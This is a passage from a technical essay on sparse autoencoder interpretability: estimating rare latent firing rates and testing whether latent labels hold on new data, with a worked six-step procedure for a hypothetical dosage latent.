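The estimate can be too low if q rarely produces some of the inputs that activate the latent. Suppose the latent also fires on texts ending in "Sydney Harbour", which are exactly as common. The true rate is then 2 in 100 million, but q produces that ending only once in 400 million samples. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it, so the estimate would be half the true rate, and the margin of error would be as small as before. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare samples that do end in "Sydney Harbour" get such large weights that the average over many repetitions is correct.

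Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to estimate how often a model's most likely next token is a particular target, when this is rare. The same calculation can estimate how often a latent fires. One of their methods samples each token more or less often according to its average effect on the target's score. The other takes a random walk through texts, using gradient-guided replacements adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They note that any method for finding inputs that cause a rare event can be used to estimate the event's probability, if the researcher can calculate the probability ratios.

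"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two importance-sampling methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, with every token drawn independently. The true rates came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, and the target tokens had rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could then run the model only 65,536 times, too few for direct sampling to produce most of the events even once. Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than direct sampling. They were also more accurate than two methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or its output scores and extrapolated to the rare event.

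Importance sampling still depends on finding activating inputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that can't be reversed. No search could find an input that gives a chosen code, but the rate at which that code occurs is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling also requires p(x), the probability of each input, which is simple to compute for independent tokens but unknown for real traffic. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second language model to define the input distribution. The result would then be a firing rate on that model's imitation of traffic.

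Wu and Hilton's accuracy figures also depend on information that would not be available in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. Without this adjustment, importance sampling on the same benchmark frequently returned zero for the rarest events, because it hadn't found a single input that caused them. The "true" rates of these events are also uncertain, since an event with a rate of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of roughly 48%.

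Parulekar and Liu work with the model's activations directly instead of searching for texts. Their method expresses a very small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a rate of 1 in 100 million is the product of eight steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance, where each step brings the activations closer to producing the event. This led to fewer estimates of zero. But the method draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, and its most extreme activations may not correspond to any possible text, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know whether users will ever make a latent fire. Parulekar and Liu tested the method only on the same small models and independent tokens.

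The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only real text and needs no second distribution. The model writes many responses to one prompt in parallel. At intervals, the method copies the partial responses that seem likely to end in the event and drops some of the others. Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 1%, and two look promising. The method might continue with 50 copies drawn from those two, which share their combined weight of 2%, and 50 drawn from the other 98, which share 98%. If ten of the promising copies end in the event and none of the others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.04%, or 0.4%. Liu and colleagues prove that such estimates are unbiased however the method groups the responses, though poor groupings make them less precise. They tested the method on safety-related outputs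 from small and large models.

A researcher could estimate a latent's firing rate this way by giving the model only the start-of-text token, as Cho and colleagues did, and counting a response when the latent fires on it. This would give the rate on text the model generates itself. Liu and colleagues did not try this, and it could be difficult with sparse latents. If a latent stays at exactly zero until its concept appears, its activation can't be used to tell which partial texts are promising, so the researcher would need to group them by another signal, such as the activations of related latents.

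## Testing a label outside the data that produced it

Labels usually come from a single corpus, but the latent later runs on many others. How often it fires on a new kind of text doesn't show whether its label still fits there.

### How a latent comes to fire on unfamiliar text

A latent's formula, ReLU(w · x + b), is a weighted sum plus an offset, with negative results set to zero. For example, a hypothetical latent labeled "medical dosage instructions" depends on how strongly the model's activations point in three directions, for medicine, quantities and time intervals. Each direction has a weight of 2, and the offset b is −5.

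| Text | Medicine | Quantity | Interval | Weighted sum − 5 | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet: two tablets every six hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| News story about a hospital | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | No |
| Recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | No |
| Workout plan in a chat | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Software log: retry five times, every 30 seconds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Suppose that in the labeller's corpus no direction ever exceeded 1. The latent then fired only when all three directions were present, and the label was right about every text the labeller saw. But if two directions are high enough, their sum can pass the cut-off even when the third is zero. The log entry activates the latent more strongly than the leaflet does.

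Zhang and colleagues describe this geometrically. The points where w · x + b equals zero form a flat boundary, and the latent fires on everything on one side of it, however far away. Real text covers only a small part of that side. They therefore distinguish two ways to measure how badly a latent matches a concept. Both use the same error,

error = prevalence × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate.

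Unlike the separation error, which uses only inputs in the data, the approximation error uses a distribution that can include other inputs. The separation error can be zero while the approximation error is large, and a label chosen by looking at examples in a corpus is evidence only about separation.

A Top-K SAE can also behave unexpectedly on a new corpus because it keeps only the *k* latents with the highest sums on each token and sets the rest to zero. A latent with a positive sum can stay silent throughout one corpus because others outrank it, then fire on another where those others have low sums, even though its own sum is no higher.

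Unrelated directions also overlap, which is how a crafted string combining 30 other concepts activated a "bridges" latent. Unusual text can have a milder version of this effect without anyone crafting it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 and its SAEs on simple children's stories that contained no typos. When they added a typo to every word of new stories, nearly 30% more different latents fired than on the clean text. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar rise on multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had a typo.

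Suresh and colleagues call the extra concepts spurious. That is plausible for the small model, whose training data contained no typos. It is less clear for Llama, whose training data surely contained plenty of them, so some of the extra latents may have been responding correctly to misspellings. Checking this requires comparing the latents' firings with their labels, because a count of active latents doesn't show whether they fired correctly.

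### An error, or a wider meaning?

Suppose a latent labeled as detecting medical dosages fires on a software log. Either the activation is an error, or the label is too narrow and the latent was never specific to medicine.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor set out in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state in an animal's brain, but a fox at dusk sometimes causes it too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox at dusk", so it is also correct when a fox causes it, and the animal can never misidentify anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that every theory of representation must deal with this problem, including theories about neural networks.

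Fodor's own solution was that one cause depends on the other. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do, so removing the link to dogs would remove the link to foxes, but not the other way round. For the dosage latent, the question is whether it would still respond to retry limits if the model had never learned about dosages. In principle a researcher could retrain the model to find out, but hardly anyone will do that for one label. The selected-effect account of function offers another solution, in which a component's history determines what counts as an error.

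Zhang and colleagues come close to accepting the disjunction. They treat the set of inputs that activate a latent as a concept, so a mismatch with the label shows only that humans have no word for that concept. They cite Nick Cammarata's reading of a neuron in an image network that fires on both cats and cars. He argues that it detects a shape they share, whereas the usual view is that it mixes two concepts. Readings like this will sometimes be right, but as a general rule they would mean that no component could ever malfunction, and a company relying on an alarm needs to be able to say that it went off by mistake.

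Calling a component a "feature" suggests that it can be wrong. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a feature corresponds to some condition outside the model, and the model uses that correspondence to carry out a task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires that misrepresentation be possible. Its example is a network that judges whether two shapes are the same and almost follows the correct procedure. For one pair of different shapes, the network's internal state is the one for "same", and it gives the wrong answer. According to the paper, it is natural to say that the network has misrepresented the pair, and this may help explain the wrong answer.

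A practical test is to look at what the model does after the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues had a latent for errors in code. When they forced it to three times its maximum activation on correct Python code, Claude wrote an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they forced it far below zero on code with a bug, Claude gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. The model evidently uses this latent as a sign of bugs, so a natural firing on clean code would be a misfire. Likewise, if the dosage latent fires on the software log and the model starts warning about overdoses, the latent has misfired. If the model instead continues sensibly about retry limits, and does so less well when a researcher switches the latent off, the label was too narrow. Many firings will have no visible effect, and for those the test is inconclusive.

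The two readings also make different predictions. If the latent responds to any amount repeated at intervals, it should also fire on loan repayments and feeding schedules, but nobody has checked this yet. The label "dosages or retry limits" makes no predictions beyond what the labeller has already seen.

### Labels that held on new data

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions also fired on relevant images. The labels still fit on this unfamiliar kind of data, which a labeller could not have predicted from text examples alone.

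However, images were new only to the SAE. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, and it had presumably learned to represent a photograph of the bridge much as it represents the bridge's name. The images are also just examples from latents that the researchers chose for their straightforward interpretations. They show that transfer happens, but not how often the bridge latent fails to fire on a photograph of the bridge or fires on a photograph of another bridge.

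Their tests of the code error latent are a better model for checking a label. It had fired on a Python function that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", which fitted several labels. They tested these in turn:

- It fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python.
- It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in a set of directions, so it was not a general typo detector.
- It fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, so it was not limited to typos in code.

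The researchers widened the label from a misspelled variable to errors in code. Each test used an input for which two labels led to different predictions, so even a handful of examples was informative. Those examples couldn't be used to estimate rates, and the researchers noted that they hadn't shown the latent covers every kind of code error.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested many labels at once. They used SAEs for two Llama models, with labels that came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and kept the labels fixed. They then ran the latents on 1,000 documents each from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's replies to chat prompts. A language model judged whether each document fitted the label, and the researchers compared its answers with the latent's firings. Their measure was F1, which is

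F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate).

F1 was similar on all three datasets, and they call the latents "fairly robust" to a change of domain.

The design makes this result weaker than it sounds. Each sample consisted of 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the dataset's documents. Such latents fire far more often than one for a named bridge, and a latent that didn't fire on biology abstracts could not be in the biology sample. The three samples probably contained different latents, so similar averages don't show that any one label scored the same on all three datasets. F1 also depends on prevalence. A latent that fires on every document gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the documents fit its label, and 0.18 if a tenth do.

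Another result in the same paper suggests that the labelling data does matter. When Jiang and colleagues used the labels to search for documents with a given property, rewriting all the labels using the Pile and LMSYS-Chat-1M improved the search on datasets similar to those two. So the labels may have been about equally good on every dataset in the first test but still had room to improve on each.

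### Labels that did not

Answerability is a harder case because the concept takes different forms in different data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, each a passage with a question, and half of the questions were answerable from the passage. They searched an SAE with about 131,000 latents, selected those whose activation on the last token best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and fitted a threshold for each. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use all of the model's activations at the SAE's layer.

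On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. The researchers then applied both, without retraining, to four other datasets:

- **IDK**, with short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD. A few latents matched the probe.
- **BoolQ**, with yes-or-no questions about a passage. The latents did badly.
- **Equations**, where an unanswerable item uses a variable whose value is missing. Several latents and the probe did well.
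- **Celebrities**, where the question asks the age of a famous person or of someone unknown. A few latents did well, and the probe did badly.

Heindrich and colleagues report that the latents' performance on new datasets ranged from almost random to better than the probes. Labelling one of these latents "unanswerable question" based on 80% accuracy on SQuAD would have been correct for some datasets but not others.

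The probes' failures suggest that SAEs are only part of the problem. Questions about a passage that leaves out the answer, an undefined variable and an unknown person have little in common except that people call them all unanswerable, so a latent could detect one kind well and be useless for the others. In the terms used earlier, SQuAD may have produced a dataset-level concept. Heindrich and colleagues found some evidence for this at an earlier layer, where the latents that worked well on BoolQ, equations and celebrities weren't the ones selected using SQuAD. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

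Some of the apparent failures could also come from the threshold. If a latent's activations are lower throughout a new dataset, it may still rank unanswerable questions above answerable ones even though all of them fall below the old threshold. An alarm using that threshold would still fail, so it makes sense to test the old threshold first and try others afterwards.

A wrong label can pass a test on held-out examples from the original task. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, looking for latents that correspond to the first letter of a token. The latent that best matched the letter *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the model's whole vocabulary was 0.55. They think the latent responds to something like a *b* near the start of a token, so the first-letter label is close but wrong for many tokens.

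The researchers also tested inputs outside the data, using SAEs for embeddings of images and of review sentences. Combinations of latents chosen to match a concept excluded almost all the artificial unseen points. Only 2.2% of those points fell inside the regions for image classes, and 0.6% inside those for reviews. This is limited evidence about labels, because the researchers included unseen points when choosing the combinations, while a labeller normally has one latent and no examples of unseen inputs. The artificial points may also have been easy to exclude, as the paper acknowledges. Even so, giving unseen points more weight raised the error on familiar images from 0.041 to 0.066 for one type of SAE.

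In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on nine image classes and left out a tenth, the tench, a freshwater fish. They then used tench images to find the combination of existing latents that best identified the fish. For Top-K SAEs, this combination had an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent in an SAE that had trained on tench. For ReLU SAEs, the combination had an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.87 for the single latent. Its precision was 94%, but its recall was only 61%.

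Latents trained on the other nine classes, such as chain saws, therefore fired on the tench, a fish, often enough to help identify it. Labels based on those nine classes would not have mentioned fish. These firings could be errors or signs of a wider concept, such as a texture, which is the disjunction problem again. The tench was also the easiest class to separate from the others, so a less distinctive class might have been harder to detect. These experiments used embeddings, not a language model's activations on individual tokens, so they illustrate the mechanism but are a weaker guide to how often it occurs in chats.

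### A test in six steps

None of these studies gives a general rate at which labels fail on new data, so each important label needs its own test.

1. **Freeze the label.** Write down the label, the activation threshold, how to count a firing and the lowest precision that would be acceptable. Leave all four alone until the test is over.
2. **Choose at least three distributions that the labeller didn't use.** One should be the data on which someone plans to use the label, and at least one should differ in format as well as topic. Two collections of web pages count as little more than one.
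3. **Sample firings by strength.** Run the latent on random passages, at most one per document or conversation. Sort the firings into bands by peak activation and draw from each band in proportion to its size. The share of correct firings is then an estimate of precision without any reweighting.
4. **Judge them blind, with random controls.** Mix the firings with an equal number of random passages from the same distribution on which the latent stayed silent. If the judge sees which token activated the latent, mark a random token in each control. The judge gets the label but not the activations. If many controls pass, the label is vague, the judge is lenient, or the latent misses a lot.
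5. **Compute the rates for each distribution separately.** Report the firing rate, precision and false-alarm rate, with intervals.
6. **Decide what to do with the label.** Keep it if it passes everywhere, and narrow it to the distributions where it passed if it fails on some. Split it if the failures share a second pattern, and withdraw it if it fails everywhere and no pattern appears.

For the intervals, the familiar margin of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) works poorly when a share is close to 0 or 1. With no correct firings in 200, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

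(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

Activation search can add counterexamples at the end, but they belong in a separate list.

### The dosage latent, tested

Suppose the label "medical dosage instructions" came from a component's strongest examples in a collection of books and encyclopaedia articles. The researcher tests the label on three new distributions, which are recent web pages, users' chats, and logs from sessions in which the model used software tools. Any activation above zero counts as a firing, and the judge reads 200 firings and 200 controls from each distribution. The researcher requires a precision of at least 70%.

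| | Web text | Chat | Tool-use logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 0.4% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Correct firings, of 200 | 170 | 90 | 12 |
| Precision (95% interval) | 85% (79–89%) | 45% (38–52%) | 6% (3.5–10%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0.06% | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| Controls that fit the label, of 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate here is the firing rate times one minus precision, a close approximation when the concept is rare. Precision fell sharply between web text and logs mainly because this rate rose 47-fold from 0.06%. Correct firings also fell, from 0.34% of passages to 0.18%, but that alone would have left precision on the logs at 75%. Dosages may be somewhat rarer in logs, but the main change is that logs contain many other things that activate the latent.

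The label passes on web text, where the whole interval is above 70%, and fails on chat and logs, where both intervals are well below 70%. The average over the three would be 45%, which happens to match chat but isn't useful for web text or logs.

The researcher then reads the incorrect firings. Of the 110 from chats, 84 are workout plans or feeding schedules. Of the 188 from logs, 171 are retry limits or repeated jobs. Of the 30 from web text, 16 fit the same pattern. A wider label, "an amount to repeat at set intervals", would cover 87% of the firings from chats, 92% of those from logs and 93% of those from web text.

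The researcher wrote the wider label to fit these firings, so it would be a mistake to publish these three figures as its precision. The label has to go through the same steps with fresh samples and at least one new distribution, such as contracts or bank statements. The controls matter more this time because, while hardly any random log entries mention medicine, many may describe something that repeats, and a judge could approve a fair number of them. The researcher should also write near misses, such as an amount with no interval or an interval with no amount.

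Until that test is done, the label to report is the old one with a narrower scope. The entry might read:

In an invented example, latent 18204 in layer 12 is labelled "medical dosage instructions", for web text only. A firing is any activation above zero in a 200-token passage, counted once per passage. The latent fires on 0.4% of web passages, 0.5% of chat passages and 3% of passages from tool-use logs. Among 200 judged firings from each source, the label was correct for 85% on web text (95% interval 79–89%), 45% in chat (38–52%) and 6% in tool-use logs (3.5–10%), so it is too imprecise to use on chat or tool-use logs. Most of the other firings there concern an amount to repeat at set intervals, but no one has tested that wider label on new data. The hit rate is not established, and on web text it could be as low as 18%. The entry also names the model version, the SAE, the labelling corpus,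 the judge and the dates of the samples.

The 18% comes from the controls. None of the 200 web passages on which the latent did not fire fitted the label, but up to 1.5% of all such passages could. The latent fired correctly on 0.34% of passages, so its misses could outnumber its correct firings by more than four to one. A probe set of dosage instructions would give a much better estimate.

Catalogues of latents often have room for only a few words per label, but "medical dosage instructions (web text only)" is enough to warn someone about to run the latent on tool-use logs.
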